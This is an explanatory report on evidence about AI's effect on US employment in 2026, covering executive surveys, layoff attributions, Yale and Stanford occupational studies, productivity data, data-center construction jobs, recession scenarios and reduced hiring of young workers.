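Nobody can observe what a company would have done without AI, and its executives may not know either. Researchers can instead compare employers or occupations that face similar economic pressure but differ in AI exposure, meaning how many of their tasks AI could do or speed up. The Kansas City Fed took the same approach to tariffs, comparing sectors by their dependence on imports. In November, a simpler comparison by the Reserve Bank of Australia found no widespread job losses from AI, but job advertisements were weakening in the more exposed occupations, Jose and Chen reported. Such comparisons can estimate an average effect across many employers, but they can't identify the cause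 of any particular layoff.

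## What executives report about AI's returns and staffing effects

Researchers have surveyed thousands of executives, who can judge what AI has done at their own companies better than outsiders can. In early 2026, critics of AI-washing cited the surveys to argue that AI could hardly have replaced thousands of workers, since most executives said it had not yet made or saved their companies money. The argument holds only if replacing people lowers a company's costs and executives notice the savings, which is truer of some companies than others.

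### Forrester's claim about readiness

The research firm Forrester said in a January 2026 press release, *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*, that many companies announcing AI-related layoffs did not have "mature, vetted AI applications ready to fill those roles." Forrester concluded that the real reasons for these layoffs were financial.

According to Forrester's blog post *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030*, the firm's analysts hear every week from clients asking how to carry out their chief executive's decision to lay off 20% of the staff and replace them with AI. When the analysts ask whether a tested application is ready to take over, nine times out of ten the client says no and hasn't started on one.

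The nine-in-ten figure is anecdotal and comes from Forrester's conversations with clients, not a survey. Companies whose software already does the work don't need to ask Forrester how to replace people, so the figure can't be generalized to all companies that blame AI for layoffs. Still, the conversations suggest that some chief executives set a target for job cuts before anyone had built software to do the work.

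Forrester's doubts were mainly about timing. It expects AI and other automation to eliminate 10.4 million US jobs by 2030, or 6.1% of the total, half of them because of generative AI. That is about 2 million jobs a year, compared with the 142,393 cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first 11 months of 2026.

### How many companies report a return

In January 2026 the accounting and consulting firm PwC (2026) published a survey of 4,454 chief executives around the world about AI's effects on their companies over the previous 12 months. More than half (56%) reported neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI, while 30% reported higher revenue and 26% reported lower costs. Each of the last two figures includes the 12% who reported both benefits.

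The 56% supports the critics, but the 26% matters more for layoffs, because a company that replaces workers with AI should see the effect first in its costs. More than 1,100 of the chief executives said AI had lowered their costs. Some of those savings may have come from payroll and some from cheaper suppliers or less waste, but the figure doesn't separate them.

The consulting firm McKinsey asked a similar question later in the year, in a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries between May 4 and June 8 (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). Of these, 37% said AI had contributed at least something to their organization's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Only 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and also called its effect significant. McKinsey surveyed people at all levels, and a middle manager may not know what has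 affected the whole company's profit.

Reported returns depend heavily on how the question is worded. Return on AI Institute's *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries, 90% of whom said their organizations got value from AI. "Value" is a much looser term than revenue or costs. The answers also covered older technology, since 50% of the organizations named analytical AI as their most valuable kind and 40% named rule-based automation. Only 9% named generative AI, the kind companies most often have in mind when they talk about replacing office workers.

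### What executives say about jobs

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest survey of AI's effect on staffing. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the team worked with three central banks and an Australian university to ask nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions. The American and British panels recruit executives by telephone and don't pay them, which helps keep out people who falsely claim to be executives.

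More than 90% of the executives surveyed said adopting AI had not affected their number of employees over the past three years. The share ranged from 81% in Australia to 95% in Germany, and was 89% in the United States. An earlier version of the paper, by Davis, Foster and colleagues (2026), gave the overall figure as more than 80%. The average effect across all companies was a 0.09% reduction in the number of employees.

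Even 0.09% of about 125 million US jobs is more than 110,000 jobs. Employers had attributed about 72,000 job cuts to AI by the end of 2025, according to the Challenger report. Nine in ten executives could therefore truthfully report no effect even if AI had caused all of those cuts.

The estimate is too rough to confirm the Challenger count. It is a net figure, so companies that hired because of AI offset those that cut jobs. It also relies on broad answer categories. Yotzov and colleagues treated every reduction of more than 5% as 7.5%. A company that cut 40% of its staff, as Block later did, would count the same as one that cut 8%, so the average could miss much of the effect of a few very large layoffs.

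The same executives expected AI to have a larger effect over the next three years, reducing employment at their companies by 0.7% on average and by 1.2% in the United States, although 63% of all the executives still expected no effect. In Britain, some of those who expected a reduction were asked how it would happen, and they expected about two thirds of it to come from hiring fewer people.

Finance chiefs in the United States gave similar answers. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 financial executives near the end of 2025. Most responses came from a survey run from November 11 to December 16, according to the Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026). Weighted to represent the whole economy, the answers implied that AI would reduce US employment by about 502,000 jobs in 2026, or less than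 0.4%. With the margin of error, the estimate ranges from about 262,000 to 741,000 jobs.

Companies with at least 500 employees expected AI to shrink their workforces by 0.7% in 2026, while smaller ones expected to add a few people because of it. Employers in finance and high-skill services, whose layoffs tend to make news, accounted for about three quarters of the expected job losses.

Some coverage made the results sound more dramatic. In the paper, 44% of the companies gave written answers indicating that AI would replace some roles or responsibilities. Fortune (2026) reported that 44% planned some AI-related job cuts, but a company can give AI a responsibility such as data entry without cutting anyone's job. Fortune also called the 502,000 jobs a ninefold increase on the roughly 55,000 layoffs attributed to AI in 2025. But the 502,000 figure is a forecast that includes jobs employers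 never fill, while the 55,000 figure counts announced cuts.

An official British survey had a similar result. According to Bank Underground's *Generative AI* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, 4% of companies that used AI had reduced their headcount because of it. Since only 23% of companies used AI, that is about 1% of all companies.

### Cuts made for AI's potential

The Return on AI Institute survey is the main source for the claim that most AI layoffs are based on what companies expect AI to do. Thomas Davenport of Babson College and Laks Srinivasan, who founded the institute, made that claim in Harvard Business Review in January 2026 and in a longer report that March. Of the organizations surveyed, 2% had made large job cuts tied to AI they had put to use, while nearly 90% had reduced or frozen hiring because they expected AI to make them more productive.

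HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* adds that 60% of organizations had cut staff in anticipation of AI, and quotes the report's conclusion that such cuts were "thirty times" as common as those made because of AI already in use. That ratio is too high to take literally. The report's 60% covers "actual or planned" reductions, so it includes cuts that had not happened. The 2% for AI already in use counts only large cuts that had been made, which leaves out any organization that introduced a working AI system and then cut a few jobs.

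The 60% figure is also hard to reconcile with the four-country survey, in which more than 90% of executives said adopting AI had not affected their staffing. The wording of the questions could explain part of the gap, since an executive who cut jobs before the software arrived might answer that *adopting* AI had changed nothing. The samples probably matter more, because about 30% of the companies in the four-country survey didn't use AI, while nearly every organization in the institute's survey was already getting value from it. The institute also advises companies on getting more from AI, so warnings about acting too early are good for its business.

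The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Of the companies that had tried AI or other autonomous technology, 80% reported reducing their workforce (Fortune, 2026). They made cuts whether or not the technology was paying off.

These two surveys asked about the layoffs themselves, while the Resume.org survey asked how companies explained them. If Gartner is right, a company's returns from AI are a poor predictor of whether it cuts jobs. That is consistent with AI-washing, but also with companies like Pinterest, which cut staff to pay for AI that had not yet earned anything.

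### What weak returns can rule out

Even if most companies see no gain from AI, a minority could still have replaced people with it. In McKinsey's survey, 14% of respondents at organizations using AI said it had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year. A much larger share, 37%, reported some effect on profit, so every organization that shrank because of AI could also have made money from it. Layoffs attributed to AI come from relatively few employers, and a survey in which most companies report no return can't show what happened at those few.

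Company-wide results can also hide replacement in one department. Suppose an insurer with $3 billion in annual costs uses AI to answer half of its customer calls and cuts 150 jobs that cost $70,000 each. It saves $10.5 million, or 0.35% of its costs. The chief executive might reasonably tell PwC that costs had not changed, even though the insurer had cut half of its call center jobs. McKinsey found that even respondents who saw no effect on total profit reported savings in particular departments, most often supply chain management, service operations and manufacturing.

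At companies that use AI heavily, its cost can cancel out the savings from cutting jobs. If AI replaces 50 people who cost $100,000 each, but the company's AI bill rises by $5 million, the company has cut 50 jobs without lowering its total costs. This is becoming more plausible, since about one in five of McKinsey's respondents said the cost of running AI had limited their organization's use of it.

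But most companies spend far too little for this to explain their answers. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, the median large company expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, and the median small one $12,500. At $100,000 a job, that large company would recover its AI budget by replacing three people. If it has seen no savings, it probably hasn't replaced many more than that. The critics' argument is therefore fairly strong for the typical company but weak for the big spenders that announce most of the layoffs.

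Returns may also arrive late. Baslandze and colleagues measured how much AI had raised output per worker in two ways, by asking executives for a direct estimate and by deriving it from their answers about revenue and employment. The second measure showed a gain of only 0.6% in 2025, but the executives expected it to reach 1.8% in 2026, close to their direct estimate of what they had already achieved. One explanation is that people become more efficient before revenue rises.

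However, a delay better explains why revenue hasn't risen than why costs haven't fallen. When software replaces an employee, the company stops paying that salary once any notice period and severance end. If a company cut hundreds of jobs in early 2025 and its costs were no lower a year later, that would be hard to explain unless it was paying contractors or a large AI bill. Layoffs could also limit AI's returns, as Mark Ma argued in Fortune, so weak results might partly result from real cuts.

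Some executives don't know what AI has saved. In the Return on AI Institute survey, 44% said generative AI was the kind of AI whose return was hardest to measure. Among organizations that formally reported AI's value to their boards or investors, 85% said they got high value from AI, compared with 15% of those that didn't measure or report its value at all. The institute attributes the difference to measuring, but companies with good results also have more reason to report them.

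Weak returns are therefore a good reason to doubt that AI had replaced workers across the economy by early 2026, but they can't disprove a specific claim, such as Salesforce's about its support staff.

### Abilities and answers later in 2026

Forrester qualified its claim that AI was a scapegoat with "at least today," and called the AI agents of the time merely "agent-ish." That description is out of date, because as of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A company that had no AI tools ready in January could have far more to work with now, particularly in software development.

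Before a capable agent becomes the "mature, vetted" application Forrester asked about, a company has to connect it to internal records, test how often it makes mistakes and decide who is responsible for them. Large companies have made the most progress. In McKinsey's survey, the share of organizations expanding their use of AI agents beyond trials rose from 27% to 40% in a year among those with more than $1 billion in revenue, and stayed at 22% among smaller ones. Almost a third of all respondents said their organization had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with AI coding agents.

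Later progress in AI doesn't change what was true when a company made its cuts. If an employer laid people off in January and had software that could do their work by November, it made a good forecast, but it would still have been wrong to say in January that AI had replaced them.

The best evidence on whether employers' answers have changed comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which surveys companies in its district each August. For *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), the bank asked companies in New York and northern New Jersey about the previous six months. The table compares its results for service companies that use AI with earlier answers, and does the same for two other surveys.

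| Survey and question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| New York Fed: laid off workers because of AI | 1% (August 2025) | 4% (August 2026) |
| New York Fed: hired fewer workers because of AI | 12% (August 2025) | 15% (August 2026) |
| Tinkoff and colleagues: expect AI to reduce the workforce within a year | 32% (mid-2025) | 39% (mid-2026) |
| Yotzov and colleagues: average effect on jobs that British executives expect over three years | −0.8% (early 2025) | −1.4% (November 2025 to January 2026) |

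All four answers moved toward fewer jobs. The New York layoffs increased more than the table shows, because the share of service companies using AI also rose, from 40% to 61%. The share of all service companies that laid people off because of AI rose about sixfold, from about 0.4% to 2.4%, but the starting level was very low and rounding makes the exact multiple unreliable. No manufacturer reported AI layoffs in either year.

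Other answers in the New York survey suggest that companies were adjusting to AI without layoffs. About 13% of the service companies using AI had hired more people because of it, almost as many as had hired fewer, and more than a third had retrained employees. AI use was also still limited, with only 17% of workers using it at the median service company that had adopted it.

Executives' expectations deserve less weight than their reports of what has happened, because they have expected more AI layoffs than they made. In August 2025, 13% of New York-area service companies using AI expected to lay people off because of it in the coming months, according to Fortune (2025). HR Dive reported that, according to the New York Fed, about the same share had expected layoffs a year earlier, but very few had made them.

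McKinsey found the same pattern on a larger scale. In mid-2026, 14% of respondents reported an AI-related reduction, less than half the 32% who had expected one a year before. The gap was the same among the 552 people who answered both surveys, so a change in who responded doesn't explain it. Now 39% expect a reduction. If expectations are as exaggerated this time, about 17% will report one. That would still be an increase, and the estimate could be too low if companies have learned to use AI agents faster than they did the year before.

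Both surveys also ended too early to cover the announcements by consumer goods and insurance companies that pushed up the Challenger count in November. McKinsey finished its interviews in early June, and the New York Fed's answers run only to August. McKinsey's staffing question also covered a period going back to mid-2025, when AI agents were much weaker.

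## What US employment data show overall

Government employment data don't depend on how executives explain their layoffs, because the Labor Department counts how many people have jobs, lose them or look for work without asking employers whether AI was the reason. Economists therefore look for AI's effects indirectly. If AI were replacing workers in large numbers, the jobs it can do should be disappearing faster than others, people who lose those jobs should take longer to find new ones, and the economy should be producing more per hour of work.

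Many researchers rank occupations by AI exposure, or by how much workers already use AI, and then compare employment in the highest- and lowest-ranked occupations. The rankings don't always agree, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*. Several clerical jobs, for example, rank high on exposure but low on use. Exposed occupations may also differ from others in how much employers overhired during the pandemic, how easily people can work from home, or how much tariffs affect them. Any of these differences could produce an employment gap that looks like an effect of AI.

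### The Yale Budget Lab study

In early 2026, the best-known evidence that AI had not disrupted the job market was a study from the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center. Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and two colleagues published the study on October 1, 2025, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). They examined how much the mix of occupations had changed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

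To measure this they used a dissimilarity index, which compares each occupation's share of all workers at two dates:

Index = ½ × the sum, over all occupations, of |later share − earlier share|

The vertical bars mean that a decrease counts the same as an increase. Suppose an economy has only three occupations.

| Occupation | Earlier share | Later share | Change, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|---|
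| Clerks | 40% | 35% | 5 points |
| Nurses | 30% | 33% | 3 points |
| Builders | 30% | 32% | 2 points |

The changes add up to 10 points, and the index is half of that, or 5. Halving the sum avoids counting each shift twice, once as a loss for clerks and once as a gain for nurses or builders. An index of 5 means that 5% of workers would have to switch occupations to restore the original mix.

The index uses each occupation's share of employment, so it would be zero if every occupation lost a tenth of its jobs. It would also stay at zero if one company replaced ten programmers with AI while another company hired ten others. It includes every shift between occupations, whatever the cause, so the researchers needed something to compare it with.

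The comparison covers two earlier periods of technological change, starting in 1984 for computers and 1996 for the commercial internet. In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix of occupations changed slightly faster than at the same stage of those periods. According to the marketing blog Stan Ventures, the index of occupational change had reached about 7 percentage points by 2002, six years into the internet period, and the more recent change was about one point higher.

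One percent of US jobs is about 1.6 million, more than ten times the cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first 11 months of 2026. The timing of the change is a better reason than its size to doubt that AI caused it, because the job mix had already begun to change faster before ChatGPT existed. Information companies, a category that includes software and publishing, had the largest shifts, but those also began before ChatGPT.

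Brookings notes that the mix of occupations changed more between 2019 and 2024 than in several earlier decades, though less than in the 1940s and 1950s, when Americans were leaving farms for factories and then offices. The pandemic is one likely reason for the faster change.

### Exposed jobs and the people who lost them

The Yale team also used exposure scores developed by OpenAI to divide workers into groups with low, middle and high exposure to AI. The high-exposure group, whose occupations AI seemed most likely to affect, had made up a stable share of all workers since early 2023. That share should have shrunk if AI were eliminating exposed jobs faster than others.

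They then did a similar check on the unemployed. If employers no longer needed people for work that AI could do, the people who had done that work should have had more trouble finding new jobs, and more of them should have been among the long-term unemployed. But whether people had been out of work for weeks or months, AI could help with roughly 25% to 35% of the tasks in their previous jobs, on average.

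Exposure scores describe what AI could do, so the researchers also tried data from Anthropic on how people use its Claude models. These data are hard to interpret because many tasks never appear in them. When the researchers ignored the missing tasks, about 70% of workers were in occupations where people used Claude largely to automate work. The share fell to a few percent when they assumed that nobody used AI for those tasks.

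*New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, the researchers' own summary for Brookings, says that their method might miss a small disruption to jobs that was just beginning but would clearly detect a large one. It also says that their results are compatible with AI hurting people early in their careers.

The lab has since repeated the analysis, with similar results. When Rogelberg reported on it in February 2026, the mix of jobs was still not changing fast enough to suggest a major disruption, and people from exposed occupations were not staying unemployed for longer. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reported similar findings in June. On October 14 the lab again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).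 These updates are stronger evidence than the original study because AI systems were far more capable by then and many more companies were using them.

*What is really happening to jobs?*, a mid-2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, found that the unemployment rate since 2022 had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. That looks more like a weaker job market for everyone than an effect of AI. But something else, such as tariffs, may have raised unemployment in the less exposed occupations, which would hide an effect of AI in the more exposed ones.

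AI could also affect workers' pay without eliminating their jobs. Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for the investment firm Apollo, used Anthropic's data on 321 occupations in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They found no effect on employment, but real wages grew more slowly in the occupations that used AI most. They think companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay. However, the slowdown was concentrated among low earners, whose pay had risen unusually fast just after the pandemic and may have been due to slow anyway.

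### Oxford Economics' productivity test

In January 2026 the forecasting firm Oxford Economics proposed a simpler test in *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy*: "If AI were already replacing labour at scale, productivity growth should be accelerating." Productivity here means output per hour of work. If 100 people process 1,000 insurance claims an hour and AI lets 90 people process just as many, productivity rises by 11%.

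Oxford Economics found that productivity growth had slowed, in a way that looked like the ordinary business cycle (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*). The firm concluded that most companies were still experimenting with AI, but said this could change quickly if AI kept improving and many companies adopted it.

The figures have improved since then but do not clearly pass the test. In the third quarter of 2026, productivity in US businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, while labor costs per unit of output fell 0.7%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Productivity growth was up from 2.1% the quarter before and above the 2.8% economists had expected, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026).

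But quarterly productivity figures are erratic. Over the full year to the third quarter, productivity grew 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. For the year to average only 2.1%, growth in the first two of those four quarters must have been a little over 1%. The 2.1% rate is higher than in most of the 2010s but close to the average since the 1940s. It is not enough on its own to show that machines have begun replacing workers on a new scale.

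Faster productivity growth wouldn't have settled the question either, since productivity can rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as better equipment or the closure of inefficient businesses. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) suggests that employers' reluctance to hire may also be limiting productivity, which would make sense if fewer people are moving to jobs where they would produce more.

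Slow growth is better evidence, but it has other possible explanations too. SIEPR lists several reasons why AI's benefits might not show up yet: AI may speed up only a small share of tasks, the steps it doesn't speed up may slow the whole process, and companies may lose output while they reorganize. As with costs, though, a delay is harder to explain at a company that has already replaced workers with AI, because its productivity rises immediately if its output doesn't fall.

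The national figure could still understate that gain if laid-off workers move to less productive jobs. Suppose a worker who produced $100 an hour loses that job to AI and finds another that produces $50 an hour. The first company now produces the same amount with fewer people, but the worker's new job lowers average productivity elsewhere.

### Layoffs and hiring in late 2026

The job market at the end of 2026 had an odd combination of few layoffs and little hiring. Employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in September, or 1% of their employees, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They hired 5.4 million, or 3.4%.

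New claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week over the four weeks to November 7, the lowest four-week average on record. There were 200,000 in the last of those weeks, down from 228,000 a year earlier. Claims data come out sooner than the layoff survey, but they leave out people who don't qualify for benefits, people who couldn't find a job after graduating, and jobs that employers eliminated through attrition. Some people with severance pay also have to wait before they can collect benefits.

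In November, Goldman Sachs economists wrote that the layoff rate had "remained historically low," although many people had feared at the start of the year that AI would cause a wave of layoffs. They expected employers to keep hiring and layoffs low for about another year, and AI to begin displacing more people after that.

The November jobs report, published on December 4, was weaker. The number of jobs fell by 6,000, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The Labor Department also lowered its figures for September and October by a combined 78,000. The margin of error for a single month's change is more than 100,000 jobs, so the department can't reliably distinguish a loss of 6,000 from the expected gain, but the revisions also suggest weaker job growth.

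The details don't suggest AI was the cause. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, transportation and warehousing 13,000, and the government 12,000. Waiters and hotel cleaners are among the workers least exposed to generative AI. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) cited interest rates and inflation as reasons for employers to hold back.

Unemployment nevertheless fell from 4.1% to 4.0%, because about 178,000 people left the labor force, which includes only people who are working or looking for work. The labor force is about 170 million, so if all 178,000 had been looking for work, their leaving would have been enough to lower the rate by 0.1 percentage points. The labor force had shrunk by about a million over the year. Retirement and lower immigration could explain much of that decline, but some people may have stopped looking because they couldn't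 find work, and the unemployment rate excludes them even if they lost their jobs to AI.

Economists disagreed about what the report meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong," arguing that the economy couldn't add many jobs because nearly everyone who wanted one was already working. But wages had risen only 3% over the year, while prices rose 3.7%. Pay normally rises faster than that when employers are competing hard for scarce workers.

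### Jobs from building data centers

AI is also creating jobs, most visibly in construction. Dong and Briggs at Goldman Sachs estimated in December that employment in the types of construction involved in data centers had grown by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the overall construction trend. Lichtenberg reports that their June estimate had been 212,000.

The 319,000 is an estimate of extra jobs, not a count of people working on data centers, and it depends on the trend used for comparison. If high interest rates reduced homebuilding, for instance, the gap between data-center work and other construction would widen even if data-center work stayed the same. Many of the jobs will end when the buildings are finished, since running a data center takes far fewer people than building one.

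Goldman estimated that, as of June, AI's overall effect in the industries it affects was a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month. At that rate, the losses would take more than two years to offset the 319,000 construction jobs. Subtracting Goldman's 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from the construction figure would not give AI's net effect on employment, because the layoffs leave out hiring freezes and attrition, and the construction figure is an estimate of employment, not of hiring.

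The building boom could be hiding some of AI's effect on office jobs in the national total. In November, contractors that do specialized work such as wiring on nonresidential buildings added 8,800 jobs, more than the drop in total employment. These jobs are little help to most people who lose office work, because a laid-off copywriter in New York can't easily become an electrician in Louisiana.

### How large an effect would have to be

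National employment figures can't prove that companies are lying about AI, though they are often taken as proof. Even if AI caused all 142,393 of the cuts that employers attributed to it from January to November 2026, and they all happened in the United States that year, the effect on the main national measures would have been tiny.

| Measure | Largest likely effect of the AI-attributed cuts | For comparison |
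|---|---|---|
| Monthly layoff rate | 0.008 percentage points | The Labor Department rounds the rate to 0.1 points |
| New unemployment claims | 3,000 a week | Claims rose by 9,000 in the week to November 7 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.08 points, if nobody found another job | It fell 0.1 points in November |
| Productivity | 0.09%, if output stayed the same | Annual growth went from 2.1% to 3.6% in one quarter |
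| Mix of occupations | 0.09 points | About 1 point between the ChatGPT and internet periods |

AI would have to cause about 160,000 extra layoffs a month to raise the layoff rate from 1.0% to 1.1%. That is more than all the cuts employers attributed to it in those 11 months.

Comparing exposed and unexposed occupations makes smaller effects easier to detect, because it focuses on the jobs AI should affect most. If all the AI-attributed cuts fell on the most exposed fifth of workers, about 34 million people, and each person laid off took three months to find another job, about 39,000 would be out of work because of AI at any time. That would raise the group's unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points, slightly more than the 0.08-point gap the Stanford comparison found in the opposite direction. Random errors in the household survey behind these rates could easily hide an effect that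 small.

Stable national data can't show whether individual companies were honest in blaming AI for layoffs, because one company's cuts barely affect the total. Block's 4,000 layoffs equal about 0.25% of the layoffs and discharges in a typical month, so the national total would look the same whether AI had replaced all of those people or none of them. The same is true of the 45 jobs at Commonwealth Bank, which admitted its mistake.

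The data rule out the possibility that AI displaced several million American workers by late 2026 without other employers quickly rehiring them. They also make a much larger wave of unannounced layoffs unlikely, because unemployment claims and recorded layoffs would have risen. They can't rule out a large effect on hiring, which neither claims nor layoffs measure.

### Whether a recession would change the picture

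Joseph Briggs of Goldman thinks AI's effect on layoffs has been small partly because the economy has been healthy. Lichtenberg reports that in October 2026 Briggs estimated that AI could eventually displace up to 9% of US workers, and argued that automation eliminates jobs much faster when the economy slows. His colleagues David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei had made a similar prediction a year earlier.

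His evidence comes from routine jobs, such as clerk, secretary and machine operator. Their share of employment fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. Computers and industrial machinery improved steadily through those decades, so technology alone can't explain why the losses came in bursts.

The pattern makes sense from an employer's point of view. A profitable company may avoid disruption by keeping people whose work it could automate. When sales fall, disruption puts less business at risk and the company has more need to save money, so it cuts those jobs. It has no reason to fill them again when sales recover.

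But machine operators work in factories, which usually lose many jobs in a recession with or without automation. The jobs never came back, which is stronger evidence of automation's effect. Automation wasn't the only reason, though, because many American factories also lost business to Chinese competitors after 2001. The evidence is better for clerks and secretaries, whose work was harder to replace with imports.

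Rogelberg reports that Martha Gimbel also expects a recession to be AI's next big test. She compared this situation to the Industrial Revolution, when trade restrictions during the Napoleonic Wars pushed British mill owners to invest in machines that displaced workers.

Briggs's estimate of nine percent of about 160 million jobs comes to 14.4 million, and the effect of losing them would depend on the timing. If AI displaced that many people evenly over ten years, it would add 120,000 layoffs a month, which might not change the published layoff rate. If half of them lost their jobs during an 18-month recession, AI would add 400,000 layoffs a month to those a recession normally causes. That many people looking for work at the same time would have a much harder time finding new jobs.

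Goldman's economists forecast growth of 2.4% in 2027 and don't expect a recession that year, so Briggs's theory may go untested for some time. Until it is tested, steady employment data will fit both the theory and the view that AI will never displace many people. A recession would also make AI-washing harder to detect, because more companies would have falling sales to hide and more would have a real reason to automate.

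The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor presented the main opposing view in a 2025 essay, which argued that AI is a "normal technology." They expect AI to change the economy a great deal, but over decades, as electricity and computers did, because companies are slow to reorganize their work. Companies bought large numbers of personal computers in the 1980s, but the economic benefits didn't become clear until the late 1990s, after companies had bought new software, retrained employees and changed how they worked.

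Narayanan also thinks much of the work will remain even when AI does the central task. He compares a job to a sandwich in which the meat is shrinking while the bun grows, because people spend more time supervising and checking AI's work. Garman described something similar at Amazon, where developers who wrote code faster spent the saved time on other parts of the job.

In November, the political writer Richard Hanania suggested that middle managers may keep employees whom AI could replace because they like having people to boss around, want someone to share the blame, or would feel bad about firing them. If he is right, low layoffs partly reflect what managers want and are a poor measure of what AI can do. But those motives would probably matter less in a recession, when senior executives would be demanding cuts, so his explanation gives some support to Briggs.

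People who expect AI to affect employment sooner argue that it differs from earlier technologies in ways that could shorten the delay. The differences SIEPR lists are the speed of adoption, AI's effect on thinking rather than physical work, and the number of occupations it affects at once. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The 4.0% unemployment rate is far below that range, but his forecast runs until 2030.

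The two sides are closer on recessions than they may seem. All of Briggs's evidence comes from what Narayanan and Kapoor would call normal technologies, which also eliminated jobs in bursts. So if jobs exposed to AI disappeared in a recession and never came back, that would not show that AI was different from earlier technologies. The better test would be how many jobs disappeared, and whether the people who lost them found other work about as quickly as after earlier recessions.

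## Young workers and hiring in jobs exposed to AI

The best evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from a decline in hiring of young people. If a company hires 60 graduates instead of its usual 100 because AI does part of the work, the 40 lost jobs are not layoffs, so they are left out of the dispute about whether companies give honest reasons for layoffs.

Payroll records can reveal hiring that didn't happen. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University first used them this way in August 2025. The latest version of their study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), reports that by June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in jobs highly exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of people the same age in less exposed jobs.

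### What the 19% compares

The records come from ADP, which runs payroll for companies with more than 26 million US workers. The researchers followed a fixed set of these companies from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time employees a month. Large companies and AI-exposed jobs make up a larger share of the sample than of the whole economy.

They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using the same OpenAI scores as the Yale team. In these scores, a task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need additional software to do so.

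Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of young workers fell 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones.

The 19% gap compares young workers in jobs exposed to AI with young workers in less exposed jobs, not with older colleagues. Almost half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that nearly a fifth of the exposed jobs disappeared. If employers had hired more young nurses or electricians for reasons unrelated to AI, the gap would have widened even if nothing had changed in offices.

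The same comparison for older workers showed no similar gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. This is the study's strongest argument that AI, rather than a general slump in office work, caused the gap among young workers, since a slump should have hurt experienced employees too.

### Why 13%, 16% and 19% are not one series

The August 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported a 13% relative decline in employment for young workers in jobs more exposed to AI, and the November version raised the figure to 16%. Both figures came from comparing young workers in more and less exposed jobs at the same company. A company that lost a customer and cut every group by 10% would not affect the estimate, but one that cut young accountants and kept young maintenance workers would.

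The 19% figure has no such adjustment. By the same simple measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in about a year. The headline figures of 13% and 19% come from different methods, so the difference between them does not show how much the gap grew.

The company-level results have become weaker. After the researchers improved how they matched job titles to exposure scores, the decline was about 7% in the most exposed group and 11% in the next. With the stricter sample rules of August 2025, the estimate for the most exposed group is less than half its original size and no longer statistically significant. The estimates still show a decline, but factors other than AI that differ between companies probably account for some of the 19%.

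### Fewer hires rather than more departures

The gap opened because companies took on fewer young people, not because they let more go. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a hire whenever someone appeared on a company's payroll who had not been there the month before, and a departure whenever someone disappeared from it. Since 2022, departures have fallen among young workers, at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, whereas more layoffs in exposed jobs would have pushed departures up there.

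*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2026) found the same pattern at companies that had adopted AI. Junior employment there fell relative to senior employment, mainly because the companies hired fewer juniors. This fits what employers told the New York Fed, which found that far more service companies had reduced hiring because of AI than had laid off workers because of it.

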